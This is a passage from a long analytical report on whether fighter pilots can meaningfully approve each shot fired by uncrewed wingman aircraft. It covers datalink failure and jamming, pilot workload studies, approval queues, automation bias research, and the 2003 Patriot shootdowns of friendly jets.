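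A relay, such as another wingman, can get the message around an obstruction or bring it within range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Shield AI's software enabled several collaborative combat aircraft to fly together and carry out beyond-visual-range tactics for the first time. If wingmen have links to one another for such tactics, those links could also carry a pilot's approval. The authentication code would prevent the relay from changing the reply it passes on.

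Passing authority to another person keeps the decision with a human but may change who makes it. The Australian test, in which the approval came from the E-7A, is a partial precedent. An operator who takes over in the middle of a fight may need several seconds to learn the reason for the wingman's request to fire. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours control by the mission leader for quick adjustments and by a command centre for concentrating forces. In one example, commanders send wingmen away from their F-35s to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The authority to approve the wingmen's shots would probably have to pass to someone else, because the F-35 pilots could no longer rely on a short-range link.

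Link 16 has a handover message that transfers control of aircraft, including remotely piloted ones, between controlling units. The message is of little use if the pilot's link has already failed. A better plan would set before take-off who takes over from the pilot, and in what order. The pilot's authority would lapse after a fixed period of silence, and the next operator's would begin after a short gap. The gap would prevent two people from holding authority at once, but the wingman could not fire during it.

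The wingman also needs to detect quickly that the link has failed. The Navy's satellite system treats a unit as having dropped out of the ordinary Link 16 network only after 60 seconds without a position report, which is longer than the example's whole launch window. A consent link would need a much shorter limit, so it would raise more false alarms.

Many drones already return to base when they lose contact, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes. In air combat, a wingman that did this could leave the pilot without support or cross an enemy's path. Flying back toward the pilot's fighter may be more useful, because the shorter distance may restore the link.

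### Does jamming disarm the wingman?

The main objection to per-shot consent is that an enemy could stop a wingman from firing without shooting it down, by jamming the pilot's replies. The same jamming could affect several wingmen at once. The objection is strongest for a force that relies on its wingmen's missiles to make up for having fewer fighters.

A short link within a formation is harder to jam than a satellite link because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the fighter is 32 km from the wingman and a jammer is 60 km from the wingman, the pilot's signal arrives about 3.5 times as strong as the jammer's, assuming equal power and simple antennas. Under the same assumptions, a signal from a satellite 36,000 km up would be about 360,000 times weaker than the jammer's. Satellite systems recover much of that loss with powerful transmitters and focused antennas, so the real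 difference is smaller.

This advantage shrinks as the enemy approaches. With the jammer 36 km away, where the example's launch window closes, the pilot's signal is only about 1.3 times as strong as the jammer's. Bringing the fighter to within 10 km of the wingman would raise that to 13 times, but would also put the pilot closer to the danger the wingman was supposed to face.

Air forces are already developing links of this kind. *Lockheed Martin tests Legion pod-to-pod HiveLink data link on F-16s* (Singsit, 2026) describes a dedicated connection between infrared sensor pods on two fighters. *Bridging the Gap*, a paper from the US Air Force's university press, argues for airborne mesh networks, in which aircraft pass messages along any available route, as an alternative to relying on satellites. No test of pilot approval over a jammed link is public.

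Jamming also weakens the case for letting a disconnected wingman fire without approval. The links that carry approvals may also carry tracks from other sensors and the reported positions of friendly aircraft. Without that data, the wingman has less information about what is in front of its missile. Letting it fire would allow some shots that would otherwise be lost, but probably at a higher risk of hitting a friendly aircraft.

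Another advantage of a consent message is its small size. *NCW 101* (2010), a primer on military networks, gives a rough rule that making a frequency-hopping radio ten times as resistant to jamming reduces its data rate by nine-tenths. At its least dense packing, one Link 16 net carries about 27,000 bits of message data per second. A 250-bit request would take about a hundredth of a second at that rate, and only about a second if the designer gave up 99% of the capacity for more jam resistance.

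The reduced data rate may be too slow for sending the evidence behind the request. A sensor image of, say, one million bits would take 37 seconds to send at the full rate and about an hour at the reduced rate. Under heavy jamming, the pilot might be able to approve the shot but have only a few words and numbers to base the decision on.

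## The pilot's workload and cockpit controls

In the 40-second example, a pilot who spends eight seconds on each request can approve four shots before the launch window closes, and fewer if an enemy missile interrupts. The eight-second figure is illustrative because there appear to be no published measurements of how long fighter pilots take to judge a wingman's request in realistic long-range combat. F-22 pilots directed uncrewed jets in test flights in 2025 and 2026, but public accounts of the flights include no workload results. The best figures come from simulators, where the pilots' job was easier than it would be in combat.

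### What the pilot already has to do

A pilot in a BVR fight does several jobs at once, and each wingman can add to all of them.

| Job | In the pilot's own jet | What a wingman can add |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Hold the right height, speed and position, and watch the fuel | Decide where the wingman should be |
| Manage sensors | Point the radar at the right part of the sky and check the tracks | More tracks, some of which the pilot's own sensors cannot confirm |
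| Talk | Exchange radio calls with other pilots and a controller | Orders to the wingman, and its status messages |
| Shoot | Choose the target and the moment, then guide the missile | A consent request for every release |
| Defend | Notice an incoming missile, turn away and release decoys | Decide whether to risk the wingman or pull it back |

These jobs tend to be most demanding at the same time. While the pilot's own missile still needs guidance, an enemy missile may already be in flight, and a controller may be calling out a new group of aircraft. Wingmen are also likely to reach their firing positions around then.

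Software can take over much of the extra work. Shield AI's software has already flown several wingmen together through long-range tactics, as Stassis reported, so a pilot should not have to steer each one. Under per-shot consent, however, software cannot approve shots for the pilot. As the software improves, approvals will probably make up a growing share of the work each wingman creates for the pilot.

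### General Cropsey's warning

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, discussed operators' workload on December 1, 2026, at I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference. According to Trevithick, Cropsey said that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators in general in real time. About uncrewed aircraft, Cropsey said the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything, "if we're not careful".

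Cropsey proposed a simpler interface, comparing it to a phone, which is complicated inside but easy to use. He said the choice should be "largely intuitive" for the person making lethal decisions in the middle of a battle, and that the Air Force should make its mistakes in simulators before it puts lives at risk.

Cropsey's warning deserves attention because his office buys the wingmen and oversees their testing. But he gave no measurements and did not say how many wingmen would be too many. He also did not single out shot approvals as the cause, and removing them would leave the pilot with most of the same data. The faster decisions he wants might even lead to more approval requests in the same amount of time, if better-connected wingmen found more targets.

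### Tablets, buttons, voice and helmets

The Air Force began with tablets because they were quick to install. In TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said a touchscreen may be the fastest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state".

Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, tried using a tablet in flight and said "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while also thinking about where another aircraft was and what it would do next. This is one person's experience, but General Atomics makes drones and had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. A tablet also takes the pilot's eyes and one hand away from the fighter's own controls.

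Fighters avoid that problem for their most urgent functions by putting switches on the stick and throttle, which is called HOTAS ("hands on throttle and stick"). A pilot could use such a switch to answer yes or no. It is harder to make sure the answer goes to the request the pilot meant, especially if a new request arrives as the pilot's thumb moves.

Voice commands leave the hands and eyes free but compete with the radio. A helmet display could put the request in the pilot's line of sight. In July 2026, BAE Systems showed a mock-up of a helmet called Project Intuity, Warner reported in Stars and Stripes. The company said it would help pilots command fleets of drones by filtering information and showing the most important items in their natural field of view. The helmet was still a developmental model, so it is too early to know whether it would reduce workload.

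These controls could be combined, with the request shown in the helmet, the supporting evidence on a larger screen, and a switch on the stick for approval. Pilots would then need the tablet only for slower work, such as planning where the wingmen should go.

### What pilots have commanded in flight

Public tests have shown that a fighter pilot can give orders to an uncrewed jet, but they have revealed little about how hard this is.

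| Date | Aircraft | What the fighter pilot commanded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 and an MQ-20 | A mock mission, using a tablet |
| Announced February 2026 | F-22 and an MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, changes of route, patrols and simulated attacks |
| Summer 2026 | F-35s flying beside the new wingmen | Nothing, because the fighters did not control the drones |
| October 2026 | F-22 and a YFQ-44A | General tactical orders, which the drone's software carried out |

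General Atomics paid for its part in the October 2025 flight, which took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range, according to TWZ.

The second F-22 test came closer to combat. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the pilot directed the MQ-20 to fly a combat air patrol (guarding an assigned area) and to carry out "simulated threat engagement tasks". Such a task could involve the pilot approving a shot, or it could equally be an order to attack that lets the software choose when to fire.

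D'Urso notes that the crewed fighters did not control the wingmen on the F-35 flights. Photographs of the jets in close formation with the wingmen can suggest otherwise. The flights could test whether the aircraft flew safely together, but not whether an F-35 pilot could direct a wingman.

The October 2026 flight involved only one wingman, so it could not create a queue of requests. No public account describes a consent request or gives a pilot's response time or workload score. The Air Force and the companies may have collected such data without releasing it.

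### How researchers measure workload

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers usually combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The questionnaire is cheap and widely used, but people complete it from memory, and a single score for a whole mission can hide ten seconds of very high workload.

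A secondary task measures how much attention someone has left. While directing the drones, the pilot might also have to press a button whenever a certain symbol appears. If the pilot starts missing symbols or responding late, the main job is probably using more attention, even if the pilot is still doing it well.

Physiological sensors can record changes during a task without interrupting it. In *Beyond performance*, researchers recorded heart activity, brain activity and pupil size while 24 participants flew simulator manoeuvres at three levels of difficulty. The participants also completed a NASA-TLX after each trial. These signals are harder to interpret in a fighter because, for example, bright light shrinks the pupils and a hard turn raises the heart rate even when the pilot has no difficult decision to make.

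Workload differs from situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. A pilot with a low workload may still have missed a threat. One way to test awareness is to pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask the pilot where the aircraft are. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen point out that pilots work in teams, so measurements of individuals can be incomplete. A useful trial of per-shot consent would record workload, awareness and the time pilots take to answer each request.

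*Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* describes an experiment fairly similar to approving a wingman's shots. Participants flew a search-and-rescue mission in a simulator while also doing a memory task. A beep announced each request from a drone, and the participant had to search nine small images for a human and answer yes or no. The drone requests had the highest priority, whereas a pilot in combat would have to put them aside to avoid a missile.

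### Fighter pilots with three simulated drones

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from Dudek's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Bundeswehr University Munich, a German armed forces university. In *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, Dudek tested ways for a fighter pilot to direct three drones by giving them tasks, such as attacking a target, instead of steering them.

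In one study, eight German Air Force pilots each completed 12 missions in which enemy vehicles tried to cross a river. The pilots had to order attacks on tanks and amphibious vehicles but spare the Humvees. They used touchscreen gestures, voice commands, or a combination of gaze and HOTAS buttons. In a quarter of the missions, they could choose among the three. Some missions included a secondary task, either answering certain radio calls or watching for red triangles.

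| Control method | Targets destroyed | Humvees attacked, out of 132 | Median NASA-TLX score | Use when pilots could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen gestures | 85.5% | 5 | 50.8 | 2.4% |
| Voice | 84.8% | 0 | 53.8 | 75.9% |
| Gaze and buttons | 81.7% | 5 | 56.3 | 21.7% |
| Free choice | 83.9% | 2 | 49.6 | Not applicable |

The Humvee counts leave out each pilot's first mission, when some may have misremembered the rules. The differences in workload were statistically significant but small, and reported workload did not correlate with the share of targets destroyed. A designer who looked only at success rates would therefore miss changes in how hard the pilots felt they were working.

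Pilots selected the wrong target least often when using voice, though eight pilots are too few to show that voice would always be safer. Crowded displays made it harder to select the right object by touch or gaze, and pilots often switched from gaze to voice when symbols bunched together. The same problem could arise when several aircraft fly close together in a BVR fight. But pilots missed more radio calls when using voice, and more visual signals when using touch or gaze. Each method competed with other tasks that used the same sense or skill, so a cockpit probably needs at least two ways to answer a request.

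In a separate full-mission study, ten pilots attacked missile launchers and then supported ground troops, with three drones and their own jet. In the debriefings, Dudek recorded 178 situations in which pilots used the control functions correctly and 39 in which they used them wrongly. Seven of the 39 were slips, such as a wrong button press or an accidental touchscreen gesture that issued an order. In another 16, pilots accepted a default altitude that left a drone above the clouds, where it could not photograph its target.

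Positioning the drones accounted for 56 of the 178 correct uses, more than might be expected. Pilots moved drones out of danger or got them ready for the next task. They still wanted to control where the drones went when the drones had more autonomy.

In a third study, six pilots rated the whole system, and most wanted more control over when they dealt with messages from the drones that required a reply. Some thought these messages interrupted the mission and that designers should avoid them. A request for consent to fire also requires a reply, but the pilot cannot put off answering for long because the launch window will close.

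An earlier experiment in the thesis compared ways of handling such messages. Participants answered spoken messages more slowly than visual ones but made fewer mistakes. They also took longer when a message gave them more freedom to decide. Dudek suggests using speech for important messages and visual displays for urgent ones. A request to fire a missile is both important and urgent, so this suggestion doesn't settle which to use.

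Checking also takes time. When the software pointed out possible problems with an order, it could help pilots notice system errors, but these exchanges took longer than ones in which it only made a proposal. In earlier work at the same university, Schwerd and Schulte found that pilots chose high levels of automation when time was short. Pilots who are comfortable with the software may therefore be the ones who press for looser rules.

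These experiments probably understate the pilot's workload in a real long-range fight. In the comparison of control methods, the pilot's own jet flew itself in a holding pattern and the targets were ground vehicles. Pilots in the full-mission tests complained that the enemy fighters were too harmless and that the simulator revealed enemy positions too precisely. However, more training could reduce the workload, since most of these pilots had little experience of working with drones.

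### Losing track of the wingmen

Pilots may start to lose track of their drones when they control only a few. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked five military helicopter pilots to assign tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. The pilots occasionally received an instruction to look at a particular drone on the map, and an eye tracker recorded how long this took.

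The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 seconds with three. With four to seven drones, the median ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 seconds, and the times were generally more scattered than with three. Shillig and colleagues interpret this as a drop in awareness of location once pilots had more than two drones. The evidence is weak because none of the differences was statistically significant and the times did not rise steadily. The pilots were also not flying during the task.

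Pilots sometimes looked at the wrong drone, often one they had used recently, before finding the right one. A pilot asked to approve a shot could likewise picture the wrong wingman and misjudge the shot. Highlighting the shooter and the target on the map would be a simple precaution.

### How many wingmen can one pilot supervise?

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many similar robots one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich and gives this formula:

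fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. If a wingman can manage alone for 32 seconds and then needs eight seconds of the pilot's time (both figures are illustrative), the fan-out, or the number of wingmen one pilot can handle, is (32 + 8) ÷ 8 = 5.

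That is too optimistic if wingmen sometimes have to wait, either because the pilot is busy with another one or because the pilot needs time to understand the situation. A later version of the formula adds the waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of eight seconds lowers the fan-out, the number of wingmen one pilot can manage, from five to three. If the pilot also spends half of every minute on their own jet, each eight-second interaction takes about 16 seconds, and the fan-out falls to 2.3. That is near the low end of the two to four wingmen per fighter that seem likely, though different assumptions would change the estimate.

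Researchers still use fan-out, for example in *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a display for supervising groups of drones. According to the paper, larger fleets can increase workload and reduce situation awareness, partly because many interfaces split information among maps, camera views and status panels.

An operator can raise fan-out by giving a single command to several robots, which spreads the interaction time among them. This works for orders such as "follow me", but per-shot consent largely rules it out for firing, because a single approval for several missiles would authorise a salvo. Software can help with the rest of the pilot's work, and perhaps fly the pilot's own jet. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined operators' workload during air combat manoeuvres when software flies the jet.

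### Five requests at once

Fan-out is an average, so it is a poor guide when several wingmen need the pilot at the same moment. This is likely in air combat, because wingmen that fly together may come within range of an enemy formation together.

Suppose five wingmen each send a request as the 40-second window opens. The request and reply spend a total of three seconds on the datalink, and the pilot takes eight seconds over each decision, handling them one at a time. The number of approvals that arrive in time is

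(launch window − link delay) ÷ decision time

rounded down, which is 37 ÷ 8, or four. The table also shows what happens if the pilot has to spend the first 15 seconds evading a missile. The launch ranges assume that the aircraft start 60 km apart and close at 600 metres per second.

| Request | Approval arrives | Range at launch | Approval arrives if the pilot evades first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 seconds | 53.4 km | 26 seconds |
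| Second | 19 seconds | 48.6 km | 34 seconds |
| Third | 27 seconds | 43.8 km | 42 seconds, too late |
| Fourth | 35 seconds | 39 km | 50 seconds, too late |
| Fifth | 43 seconds, too late | None | 58 seconds, too late |

Evading the missile cuts the number of approved shots from four to two, but the number lost depends on when the warning comes. If it comes seven seconds into the second decision and the pilot has to restart that decision, the second approval arrives after 41 seconds and only the first shot goes ahead. If it comes after the pilot has answered the fourth request, all four shots go ahead.

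Waiting for approval also brings the fourth wingman much closer to the enemy than the first. It fires from 39 km, only 3 km before the limit. Approving the shots in a poor order could make this worse. If one target will leave its launch window in 12 seconds, the pilot can approve that shot in time only by taking it first. The software should therefore put the most urgent requests at the top, unless the pilot considers another target more dangerous.

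If the pilot made each decision one second faster, approval for the fifth shot would arrive after 38 seconds, in time to fire. With no link delay, it would arrive at exactly 40 seconds, just as the window closes. The pilot could approve only two shots in a 20-second window and none in a five-second window.

Eight seconds is not obviously slow for a decision to shoot. In Dudek's secondary tasks, pilots typically took about 1.3 seconds to press a button after a red triangle appeared and about 2.5 seconds to answer a radio call with one word. Those responses required almost no judgment. A pilot considering a shot would also have to find the target on the display and read the evidence of its identity.

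If the requests were spread out to arrive every ten seconds, the pilot could answer each one before the next, but would spend eight of those seconds on approvals. That would leave two seconds for flying, watching the radar and avoiding being shot down.

Remote operators of automated road vehicles face a similar queue. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of helping such vehicles past roadworks, with up to four requests at once. Requests went unattended longest when operators had four and shortest when they had one. Operators also differed most from one another with four requests, which suggests that an Air Force limit based on the average pilot would be too high for some. Control designs that automated more of the manual work helped operators handle more vehicles. The operators were not under attack, so the study supports the general pattern but not any particular limit for wingmen.

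### Would a second person remove the limit?

A second crew member would help, especially during an evasive turn. *Always in (partner) action* explains that in two-seat fighters such as the F/A-18F, the person in front usually flies and navigates while the person behind may run the weapons and sensors. If the person behind handled all the wingmen's requests to fire, approvals could continue while the pilot evaded a missile. Hard manoeuvres would still make it difficult to read a screen or reach a control.

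The F-22 and F-35 have only one seat, so their pilots would have no second crew member to help. TWZ reports that the Air Force has told Congress it is considering the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX as later controllers for the wingmen. A crew of two could answer eight requests in the 40-second window instead of four only if both gave approvals their full attention, which would leave nobody to fly the jet.

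Sharing the work also creates coordination problems. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* compared a team of three operators who had three drones with a single operator who had three drones and software aids. The participants, who were experienced military drone operators, had to report vehicles entering and leaving an area. The team missed 1% of the entrances and exits, compared with 3% for the single operator. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of three and a half. In air combat, a duplicate could mean two people approving shots at the same aircraft while another request expires. The software would have to give each request to one person and let everyone see who had it.

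An operator on an airborne radar aircraft, like the one who approved the Australian shot, has an easier job than a fighter pilot, and several operators could share the requests. If each decision still took eight seconds and the link delay were still three seconds, three operators could approve 12 shots in the window.

That estimate assumes the operators already understand the fight. If each operator needed ten seconds to catch up after a pilot passed on the requests, each could approve three shots instead of four. The longer distance might also add link delay and make jamming easier. An enemy that drove off the radar aircraft could remove all the extra approvers at once.

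Adding people therefore raises the limit without removing it. At the example's rate, 12 wingmen that might all fire together would need three people doing nothing else during the launch window. Using them this way would reduce the savings that make uncrewed wingmen attractive.

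## Whether fast approvals are real decisions

A pilot who approves four shots in 40 seconds may have judged each one, or may have approved them all without judging any. The approvals look the same in both cases unless one of the requests is wrong. A useful test of an approval is therefore whether the pilot would have refused a wrong request, and had the information, time and freedom to do so.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fighter pilots are making real decisions when they quickly approve an uncrewed wingman's shots. Evidence from airliners, laboratory tasks and air defence crews suggests that people can easily approve a wrong action when the software is usually right. Military training may reduce this problem, but no public data show how much it does so in a cockpit.

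### What counts as a real decision

A request to fire can be wrong because the target is friendly, because its track number has jumped to another aircraft, or because the enemy has turned for home and is no longer worth a missile. A pilot may be good at catching one of these errors and bad at catching another.

The pilot can catch a mistaken request to fire only if it looks different on the display from a correct one. Suppose a friendly jet with a dead transponder and an enemy fighter both appear as a red symbol with the word "hostile". Even a careful pilot would approve both shots, and more time to look at the symbol would not help.

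The pilot also needs time to take in the difference. Two seconds may be enough for a target the pilot has followed for minutes, but eight may be too few for one that has just appeared. Finally, the pilot must be free to refuse. If commanders treat every lost shot as a failure, or instructors teach pilots to trust the software, pilots may not use the "refuse" button even when it works.

Rubber-stamping means approving requests so routinely that the approver would not catch a wrong one. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. But a pilot can also rubber-stamp because the display is poor or because they were ordered to trust the system, and training against automation bias would not fix either problem.

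### Why a high score proves little

Suppose that 2 of every 100 requests are wrong. A pilot who approves everything decides correctly 98 times but stops no wrong shots. A more careful pilot catches 90% of the wrong requests but also refuses 5% of the good ones. This pilot decides correctly only about 95 times, but stops an average of 1.8 of the 2 wrong shots.

| Pilot | Wrong requests refused, out of 2 | Good requests refused, out of 98 | Right answers, out of 100 |
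|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Careful | 1.8 | 4.9 | 94.9 |
| Equally perceptive, but quicker to approve | 1.5 | 1.0 | 98.5 |
| Refuses one request in 15 at random | 0.1 | 6.5 | 91.6 |

Approval rates are no better as evidence of real decisions. The careful pilot and the pilot who answers at random both approve about 93 requests in 100, even though the random pilot doesn't know which requests are wrong.

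Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates two qualities that these scores mix together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong requests from good ones. Bias is which way the person leans when unsure. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong requests refused) − *z*(share of good requests refused)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the careful pilot, that gives 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. The random pilot scores zero.

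The third pilot in the table has the same sensitivity as the careful one but leans toward approval, refusing only 1% of good requests and catching about 73% of wrong ones. This pilot has the best accuracy of the four but approves about 0.55 wrong shots per 100 requests, compared with 0.2 for the careful pilot. An air force that ranked its pilots by accuracy would place this pilot above the careful one, despite almost three times as many wrong approvals.

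How cautious the pilot should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with approving everything, the careful pilot stops 1.8 wrong shots but gives up 4.9 good ones, or about 2.7 good shots for each wrong one. That is clearly worthwhile if the wrong shots would hit friendly fighters, but less clearly so if they would only waste missiles on retreating enemies.

A pilot should also lean toward approval when wrong requests are rare. Before the pilot looks at the evidence, the odds are 49 to 1 that the request is good. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a lost good one, the pilot should refuse only when the evidence is at least 4.9 times as likely to appear with a wrong request as with a good one. So a pilot who approves nearly everything may be exercising good judgment. To find out, someone has to count how many wrong requests and how many good ones the pilot refuses.

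### Consent in an airliner cockpit

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports one of the experiments closest to per-shot consent. It studied arrangements in which a machine proposes an action and the human must agree to it. Olson and Sarter asked 30 pilots of the Boeing 757 airliner to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained conflicting goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

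The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing when the automation was carrying out an instruction badly, most of all when it did more than they expected. With a wingman, a comparable error might be approving a shot at a track without noticing that the request covers two missiles.

Olson and Sarter traced the failures to poor feedback from the systems and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do next. Both problems could arise with a wingman, whose software the pilot knows mainly through a display.

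The experiment is more relevant than most because qualified pilots gave or withheld consent in a cockpit. But they were not under fire, and the automation dated from the 1990s or earlier. A modern display could give better feedback, while a long-range fight would add time pressure, which made the airline crews perform worse. People in the Air Force also knew of the risk. Olson, an Air Force major, also wrote *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) at its staff college.

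### Advice that is usually right

An older targeting experiment suggests that the form of a computer's advice affects how well people decide. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 people computer aids for choosing whom to engage. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended a decision. When the aids were usually reliable, their occasional errors reduced accuracy more if the aid recommended a decision. This is relevant to consent requests because they also recommend a decision. However, the participants worked at a desk on a ground battle, so the experiment resembles a cockpit only in the kind of choice they made.

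More accurate software can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong requests from 2% to 1%, but pilots relax and catch 70% of them instead of 90%. Wrong shots approved would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per 100 requests.

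The largest recent experiment used a task that sounds much like a pilot's. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

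Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every one wrong. About half the advice was right, so these figures measure how much people relied on it, not how often they made errors.

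A repeat of the experiment with military participants is more useful for this question. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail.

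The cadets abandoned a correct answer because of wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These rounds include those in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They scored 77% during practice, against the civilians' 52%, though the model adjusts for this. They also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but they did not test this. The cadets' trust also looked better founded in one respect, because they changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested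 advisers.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The calculation covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer. Without a count that excludes those rounds, nobody can calculate the cadets' sensitivity from the published totals.

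The time limits in this experiment are close to the illustrative eight seconds for a pilot's decision, but most other conditions were easier. The cadets only had to check a picture, without flying an aircraft or facing an enemy. They also formed their own view before receiving advice, whereas a consent request already contains the software's conclusion, so a pilot in a hurry may never form a separate view. But a fighter pilot would have years of practice, while the cadets had five rounds. The 8.3% figure is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead people with some military training, but it is a poor estimate of how often it would mislead a pilot.

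*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure more directly, in an experiment on AI advice in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although the researchers note that the way they simulated the pressure may explain this. It did make participants rely more on the AI, and wrong advice appeared to do more harm. But the AI also seemed to reduce the overall decline in performance caused by hurrying.

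This result is hard to apply to a cockpit. In pathology, a person can move an estimate part of the way toward the AI's. A pilot either approves the shot or doesn't, so relying slightly more on the software might have no effect, or it might determine whether the pilot approves.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. These shootdowns are among the clearest failures of human control over a missile system. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in that war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist, investigated the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory.

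The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22. Its identification transponder had a fault the aircrew did not know about, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the jet descended, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery's crew sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

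The crew had about a minute to decide, which is longer than the launch window in the 40-second example, but they lacked good information. The software's criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to use. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew did not have the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

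The crew could have held fire, but their training also pushed them toward firing. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

The second shootdown is more troubling for anyone designing an approval button because it happened after commanders had added a safeguard. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a chance to check again.

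Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. Because the battery was in automatic mode, that amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor flew toward the false track, searched with its own radar and found a US Navy F/A-18.

A human action had released the weapon, but no one had decided to fire it at that moment. The officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. A pilot could make the same mistake if "approve" meant "get into position" in one mode and "launch" in another.

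Even a very accurate classifier can produce a high share of wrong targets when most aircraft are friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken engagements amounted to roughly one in 20,000 flights but almost a fifth of American Patriot engagements. The share of wrong requests from a wingman would likewise depend on the number of friendly aircraft nearby as well as the quality of its software.

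The historical Patriot cases differ from fighter combat in important ways. The crews worked on the ground, mainly against ballistic missiles, with a system designed to operate largely automatically. Requiring consent for each shot would have prevented the automatic launch at the F/A-18. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position to a pilot reviewing a wingman's request. It had to decide quickly, based on a symbol, a label and a missing transponder reply.

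Drawing on 35 years of work with Patriot, Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American policy required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

Distrusting the machine can also lead to errors, however. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. A pilot who refused every request that looked odd could make a similar mistake by dismissing a correct warning that an approved target was friendly.

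### Do crews judge their own shots any better?

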